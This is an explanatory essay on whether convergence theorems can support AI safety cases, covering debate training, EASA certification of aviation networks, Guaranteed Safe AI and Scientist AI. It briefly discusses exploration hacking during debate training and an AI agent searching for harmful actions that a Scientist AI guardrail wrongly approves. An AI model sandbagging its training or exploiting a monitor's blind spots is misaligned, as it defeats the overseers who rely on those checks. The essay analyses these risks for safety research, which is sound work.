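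If ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, and we ignore the constant, the bound on the total loss is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. The loss would be 1,000,000 if every decision were as bad as possible, so the bound is a tenth of the worst case. Making four times as many decisions halves the bound per decision. With fewer than 10,000 decisions, the bound is larger than the worst case and guarantees nothing.

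The square root comes from online convex optimisation. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) studies a learner that must choose a point before seeing the cost function for that round, much as the agent must answer before a debate scores its answer. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) summarises Zinkevich's result that, if the costs are convex, gradient descent's total cost after n rounds is at most O(√n) more than that of the best single choice in hindsight. Zinkevich's learner sees the whole cost function after each round, whereas a debate scores only the answer the agent gave. Flaxman and colleagues extended the method to this harder setting.

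The constant can matter a lot. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the total regret is at most 1.5DG√T, where D is the diameter of the set of allowed choices and G bounds the gradients. With D = 10 and G = 1, the constant is 15. If the low-stakes bound had the same constant, it would allow a loss of 1.5 million in the example, which is more than the worst possible loss. The bound would guarantee nothing until the agent had made 2.25 million decisions.

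Without convexity, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, rather than to √T. If the loss in every round is the double well and the learner settles in the shallower valley, its regret grows by about 0.2 per round, reaching about 200,000 after a million rounds. The average regret per round never falls below 0.2, however long training continues.

Christiano acknowledged that the bound is proved only for convex losses, but expected SGD to do about as well on neural networks. He may be right, but this prediction needs evidence. Buhl and colleagues' evidence for the third claim is that the company has configured continued training correctly, for instance with frequent enough updates, but correct configuration would not show that regret grows as √T.

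Mistakes in the training objective add another term. Buhl and colleagues give the fuller bound as O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. With ε′ = 0.05, and again ignoring constants, the first term's contribution per decision falls from 0.1 after a million decisions to 0.01 after 100 million, while the second's stays at 0.05 however long training continues on the same flawed objective.

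### Citing a convex theorem for the first claim

Suppose a developer cites a convergence theorem for convex losses, fully checked in Lean, as evidence that debate training reached a global equilibrium.

| What the case needs to show | Evidence in the sketch | Would the theorem show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient equilibrium models exist | A proof | No, although a convex regret bound is part of that proof |
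| Training has settled locally | Diminishing returns, reasonable outputs | No, unless its hypotheses hold near the final weights |
| Training can find a global equilibrium in realistic time | A result for tabular games | Only if the training problem is convex |
| Exploration hacking is the main way to miss it | None | Only if the training problem is convex |
| The model has not passed up large rewards | Exploration guarantees, not yet available | Only if the training problem is convex |

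If the training problem were convex and the other hypotheses held, every local minimum would be global, and the theorem would settle the last three rows at once. But the developer has to show that a local equilibrium is global, and assuming convexity assumes this. Even the debater with a single weight and two replies has a non-convex loss. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that learning theory can show when training gets close to the optimum, but "only if everything is convex", and hopes for theories closer to real networks.

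A theorem about minimising one loss also does not cover a game between two players. Suppose Alice chooses a number a to raise the payoff ab, while Bob chooses b to lower it. Each player's problem is linear and therefore convex. But if both take gradient steps at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium at a = b = 0 by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, they are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started.

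TorchLean's contraction theorem would be a better choice. Its map doesn't have to be the gradient of a loss, so the theorem can also cover games. If each player in the example pays a small penalty, 0.05a² for Alice and 0.05b² for Bob, the combined map has μ = 0.1 and L² = 1.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901, so the players converge. The penalties make this small game satisfy the theorem's hypotheses, but they would not be enough for two large networks.

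### Turning hypotheses into subclaims

Buhl and colleagues write their argument in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. An imported theorem fits into this notation as an argument by substitution, which replaces a claim with another that is easier to support. Such an argument needs a side-claim explaining why the replacement captures the important parts of the original. A developer who cites the contraction theorem replaces a claim about the program that ran with one about an idealised update, so the side-claim has to cover every difference between the two.

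The developer can write the safety case honestly by giving each hypothesis of the theorem a separate subclaim, with its own evidence and defeaters. Let R be the region of weights in which the theorem is supposed to apply.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The two debaters' combined map is strongly monotone on R, with a stated μ | A proof for these networks and this reward | R contains two equilibria |
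| The map is Lipschitz on R, with a stated L | A proved upper bound | Measurements along one run can only show that L is at least some value |
| The learning rate is below 2μ/L² | Training logs, together with proved values of μ and L | The developer chose the rate by trial and error |
| The weights enter R and stay there | Measurements, or a step in the code that keeps them there | A loss spike throws the weights out |
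| Each real update stays within a stated distance of the ideal one | Error bounds for sampling, the optimiser and rounding | The run used AdamW, clipping or too few debates per step |
| The Lean statement matches the claim in the safety case | Review by an expert who knows the training method | A definition contains an extra assumption |

Lean's certificate can't fill any row of this table, although further Lean proofs could help with the first two. The subclaim in the strong monotonicity row is false for ordinary networks if R is the whole space of weights. A strongly monotone map can be zero at only one point, but any equilibrium of such a network normally has copies elsewhere, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function.

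The developer can reduce R to a small region around the final weights, where the subclaim might be true. The theorem then supports the claim that training has settled at a local equilibrium, but no longer helps to show that this equilibrium is global, as the developer wanted. By listing the hypotheses separately, the developer finds this out while writing the case rather than during review.

A safety case should take a theorem's hypotheses from the theorem itself, not from someone's summary. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* concerns a widely cited convergence theorem for actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The theorem is false as researchers commonly retell it, because the retelling leaves out an assumption that keeps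 a quantity bounded, and without that assumption learning can diverge. A developer who relied on the retelling would have omitted this assumption from the safety case.

Giving each subclaim a probability makes a weak one harder to overlook. Buhl and colleagues treat their claims as simply true or false to keep the sketch readable, but say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities. If the six subclaims in the table were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 per cent.

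Some developers may cite a convex bound only to explain their choice of learning-rate schedule, for which it can be a good guide. They can put the theorem with the background material, which is shown in grey in the notation, and support the claim of convergence with measurements. The case then doesn't depend on convexity or the theorem's other hypotheses.

### The authors' verdict and later replies

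Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap, and they expect reliable human judgements to be among the hardest things to secure. They also limit the argument to low-stakes settings, which probably excludes the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still see a use for it, because an early system that did safety research under careful restrictions might count as low-stakes.

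The debate theory also leaves open the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a short account of the protocol. In an online discussion of it, Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether such arguments are a problem in practice. She objected that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, replied that obfuscation now threatens only the protocol's ability to accept true claims, and that many people should find this a significant advance. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way.

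The corrected definition of stability partly answers her objection. It allows a conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims, but s then equals q. For four subclaims and a depth of five, this reduces an honest Alice's guaranteed reward to 1/4,096, compared with 1/64 for an argument that can survive one failure. The protocol no longer excludes fragile arguments, but it gives a much weaker training signal for them. Irving agreed with Barnes that the field needs better experiments. It is still unknown how often real questions have stable arguments.

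The debate sketch specifies the training method in advance and continues training during deployment, so it partly avoids the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers justify a system's safety only after building it. But a developer who trained a model first and then looked for a convergence theorem to cite would still face this objection.

Other researchers question how much safety honest answers provide. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and answer honestly, yet still disclose harmful information in the transcript. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honest answers to aligned actions among their open problems.

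## Training guarantees in aviation certification and in proposals for provably safe AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working since 2019 on how to approve neural networks for use in aircraft. It asks developers to bound a network's error on new data, but such bounds are usually too loose for large networks, so most of the evidence comes from testing and monitoring. Two proposals for advanced AI would rely more on mathematics. Guaranteed Safe AI asks for a proof about a finished system's effects on the world, which does not depend on how training went. Scientist AI relies on the global optimum of a training objective.

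### What EASA asks developers to show

EASA first ran two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. Conventional aviation software implements requirements that engineers wrote beforehand, but a network's behaviour also depends on its training data. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee that training on sampled data would carry over to unseen data in operation.

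*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the development process that came out of the first CoDANN project. Developers set requirements, collect data, train and select a model, and evaluate it on test data. They then move the model to the hardware it will run on, verify it again there, and check that the data met the requirements. Cima and colleagues call the training step "self-explanatory". A convergence theorem would apply to that step, but developers judge training by testing the model it produces.

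Cima and colleagues also warn that developers can lose the guarantee if they evaluate several models on the same test set without careful controls. The margin of 1.5 percentage points for a test on 10,000 examples applies only if developers chose the model before testing. If developers pick the best of 1,000 models on those examples, the bound has to hold for all 1,000 at once, and the margin grows to 2.4 points.

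In its 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance ahead of binding rules, EASA turns the process into numbered objectives. One of these, LM-04, is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. But as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA acknowledges in the concept paper that bounds from statistical learning theory are typically too loose for large networks.

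Many of the other objectives refer to the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system should work. EASA asks developers to measure performance on the test set, to check that sensor noise does not disrupt the model's output anywhere in the domain, and to test the model in adverse conditions, including some outside the domain. Developers must also assess any differences between the training platform and the final one, such as different mathematical libraries, unless they do all the verification on the final platform. Both options are practical alternatives to a proof about rounding.

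The tests have to cover every pair of the domain's parameters. For example, ten parameters, such as visibility and altitude, with five levels each have 9.8 million complete combinations but only 1,125 pairs of levels. A test set can cover every pair without ever combining fog, dusk and a wet runway, so it could miss a fault that appears only when all three occur together.

A generalisation bound also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to ensure that inputs fit the distribution identified during development, and they recommend monitoring for this while the system runs. A monitor can miss some changes, but it tests this assumption during operation, and there is no comparable monitor for convexity.

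### Bounds computed on aviation networks

EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to find out which methods work in practice. The project's tasks were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues computed generalisation bounds for networks used in aviation tasks. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to choose a model could pick the worse one.

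In EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, developers use bounds before training to help determine how much data they need. After training, they check the bounds against the finished model.

The first use can require a very large number of examples even for small networks. Christensen and colleagues use a network with about 21,000 weights for collision avoidance. For a network of that size with 32-bit weights, all written out in full, the compression bound requires about 94 million independent examples to guarantee that the error on new data is within 5 percentage points of the training error. A shorter description of the weights would reduce that number, but nobody knows before training how short the description will be.

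Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations, error analysis and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A developer first scores how badly the model did on, say, 999 fresh examples and takes the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, the set has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the right answer. This guarantee holds for any network and any training method, although a poor network will produce large, unhelpful sets.

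An average accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Galibert and colleagues ask what 95 per cent accuracy means and how the errors in the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed. For example, an inspection system that finds 95 per cent of all damage might miss every case of lightning damage.

They also compare ways to assess the stability of the training algorithm, meaning how much the trained model changes when the training data change a little. They rate statistical methods suitable and formal methods unsuitable, because the training algorithm is "probably too large". The stability bound for SGD is a proven result of this kind, but it applies only to an idealised algorithm, and its strongest version needs a convex loss. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* also examines where formal methods could help.

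### Checking every input

For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues replace the generalisation bound with an exhaustive check. They can do this because a lookup table already lists the correct advice for the pilot in each situation, such as a strong turn to the left. The full table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB.

They therefore train small networks to reproduce the table and then run each network on every entry. A second, smaller table stores the entries the network gets wrong. When the system runs, it checks the second table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. Christensen and colleagues built this combination, called a Safety Net, for simplified systems that avoid collisions by turning or by climbing and descending.

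| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers trained on all the entries because the goal was memorisation. They trained each network five times and kept the best version. The optimiser affects only how much memory the system needs. If a run had ended in a poor local minimum, the table of corrections would have been larger, but the system's answers would still have been right.

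The guarantee covers only the situations in the table. When a real encounter falls between entries, the program uses the nearest one, and the check does not show that this is safe. A full system would also have far more entries. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion per network for the drone version.

Exhaustive checking is impossible for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, and nobody has a table of the right responses.

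Christensen and colleagues argue that their method satisfies LM-04 because the gap between training error and error on the table is exactly zero. This is their own interpretation of the objective, and EASA has not ruled on it.

### The rules in 2026

EASA published Proposed Issue 03, a draft of its next concept paper, in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). It also splits LM-04 into two objectives, one that applies before training and one that applies after. Christensen and colleagues say that statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks, and they claim only that Safety Nets meet the second.

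EASA is also drafting regulations. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) listed only the first proposal, so the specific rules for machine learning were still at the proposal stage.

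In the same paper, EASA suggests questions for national authorities to ask developers. The questions cover how developers selected the data, how they verified generalisation and robustness, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment, but not whether the optimiser converged.

EASA says that an AI tool may not need qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Lean's kernel provides this kind of verification for proofs that language models write. Guaranteed Safe AI would apply the same principle to AI systems' actions in the world.

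### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the three components of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can then check the proof.

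Verifying an AI system's output does not require a theorem about the optimiser that trained it. Suppose an AI system proposes valve settings for a chemical plant, and a verifier proves that these settings will keep the pressure in the modelled plant below a limit. The proof is valid whether the system's training reached a global optimum, stopped at a poor local one or barely started. A badly trained system would just propose fewer settings that pass.

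A verifier with limited computing power may be unable to find an exact proof, so Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker quantitative guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They rank verification methods on a scale from testing to formal proof. Between these are methods guaranteed to give the right answer only in the limit of unlimited computation. Like a convergence theorem without a rate, this guarantee doesn't establish how reliable an answer is after a finite amount of computation.

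Any error in the world model adds to the risk. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the probability of harm is at most one in a million, but the model's probability for an event can be wrong by up to 0.01. The proof then guarantees only that the real probability is at most about 0.01, which is ten thousand times the bound under the model. If a neural network learned the world model from data, developers also have to show that it learned accurately, and all the difficulties with theorems about training apply here too.

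*Position*, a 2025 defence of formal methods, distinguishes proving that a trained model has a safety property from using formal methods to guide training towards that property. Such guidance could make a safe model easier to find, but without a convergence theorem, a developer would still have to verify the finished model.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. The Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for a second AI system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. A program would block the action if that probability was too high.

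The safety argument relies on the global optimum of the training objective. Given the data and a starting probability for each theory, the laws of probability determine one right answer to every question. Bengio and colleagues want an objective whose global optimum is a network that gives exactly these answers. That network could not adjust its answers to serve a hidden goal, because any adjustment would make its predictions worse.

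For a single question, it is easy to prove that there is only one optimum. Suppose the right probability is 0.3 and the network answers q. Its expected loss is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

which is convex in q and has its only minimum at q = 0.3. But training changes the network's weights, and the loss is not convex as a function of those. We therefore know which answers would be best without knowing that training will find them. The theory of debate training leaves a similar gap.

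Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network with limited computing power will only approximate the right probabilities. They argue that more computing power should bring it closer, making it safer as well as more accurate. By contrast, an agent with a flawed reward may become more dangerous as it gets better at earning that reward. This difference is a good reason to prefer their objective, but it does not bound the error of any particular network. They also plan to train on questions generated by the system's own world model, which would help with situations that rarely appear in real data.

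Even a network very close to the optimum can be badly wrong about a rare question. Suppose one training question in a million concerns an action with a 0.99 probability of causing harm, and the network estimates that probability as 0.01. This mistake raises the average loss by about 0.0000045. The improvement that Schaipp and colleagues got from a better learning rate was about 2,000 times as large, so nobody would notice the mistake on a loss curve. If the second AI system searches for actions that the guardrail will approve, it could find this action and propose it often.

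### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. One critic of this paper and of Guaranteed Safe AI objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers can prove that a program follows its specification, but nobody has proved that a self-driving car will never crash.

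The critic's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If verification had removed every software failure, the failure rate would have fallen only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

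Many of the dangers people worry about most are harder to model than an aircraft landing. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, we would need to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating them would also require detailed measurements of their starting state.

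Defenders reply that the critic is attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. A manufacturer could try to prove that a synthesiser cannot make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, without having to prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless. One defender, who co-wrote *Provably Safe Systems*, adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, just as programmers can write code with a proof in mind. An untrusted AI system could then supply a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design.

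That works best when the designer controls everything the proof describes. A sceptic in the same discussion accepted that we may one day prove a complex program does what its owner wants, but doubted that anyone could prove it harms nothing else. For example, a series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would have to describe every system the program might affect.

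The defenders also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and systems such as ProofLoom suggest they were right. But the critic's objection concerns the model of the world and the definition of harm, which must be specified before anything can be proved. ProofLoom's results support that point too, since an expert still has to check each theorem's statement.

### Which objections apply to theorems about training

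The objection about symbols is much weaker against a theorem about training, because a training run is itself a computation on numbers. Developers can record the starting weights and the data exactly, which nobody can do for the starting state of a human body. The objection applies in full only when a developer uses the theorem to support a claim about what the model will do in the world.

| Objection | Theorem about training | Proof about a deployed system |
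|---|---|---|
| The world is too complex to model | Applies only to claims about effects in the world | Applies, unless the claim is narrow |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | Does not apply to the run itself | Applies to people and the environment |
| Harm is hard to define | Applies to the choice of loss | Applies to the safety specification |
| Real arithmetic differs from exact arithmetic | Applies at every step | Applies, unless the proof covers rounding |
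| The loss may not be convex | Applies if the theorem assumes convexity | Does not apply |
| The real system may not be the one in the proof | Applies to the program and the data | Applies to the hardware and the model |

The critic illustrates the last objection with a chatbot. Even if its maker publishes a valid proof, users cannot tell whether the proof describes the model answering them. Cryptographic proofs of training can partly address this by linking a set of weights to a declared training run. Users would also need evidence that each answer came from those weights, and the critic thinks that would require continuous inspections that AI companies are unlikely to accept.
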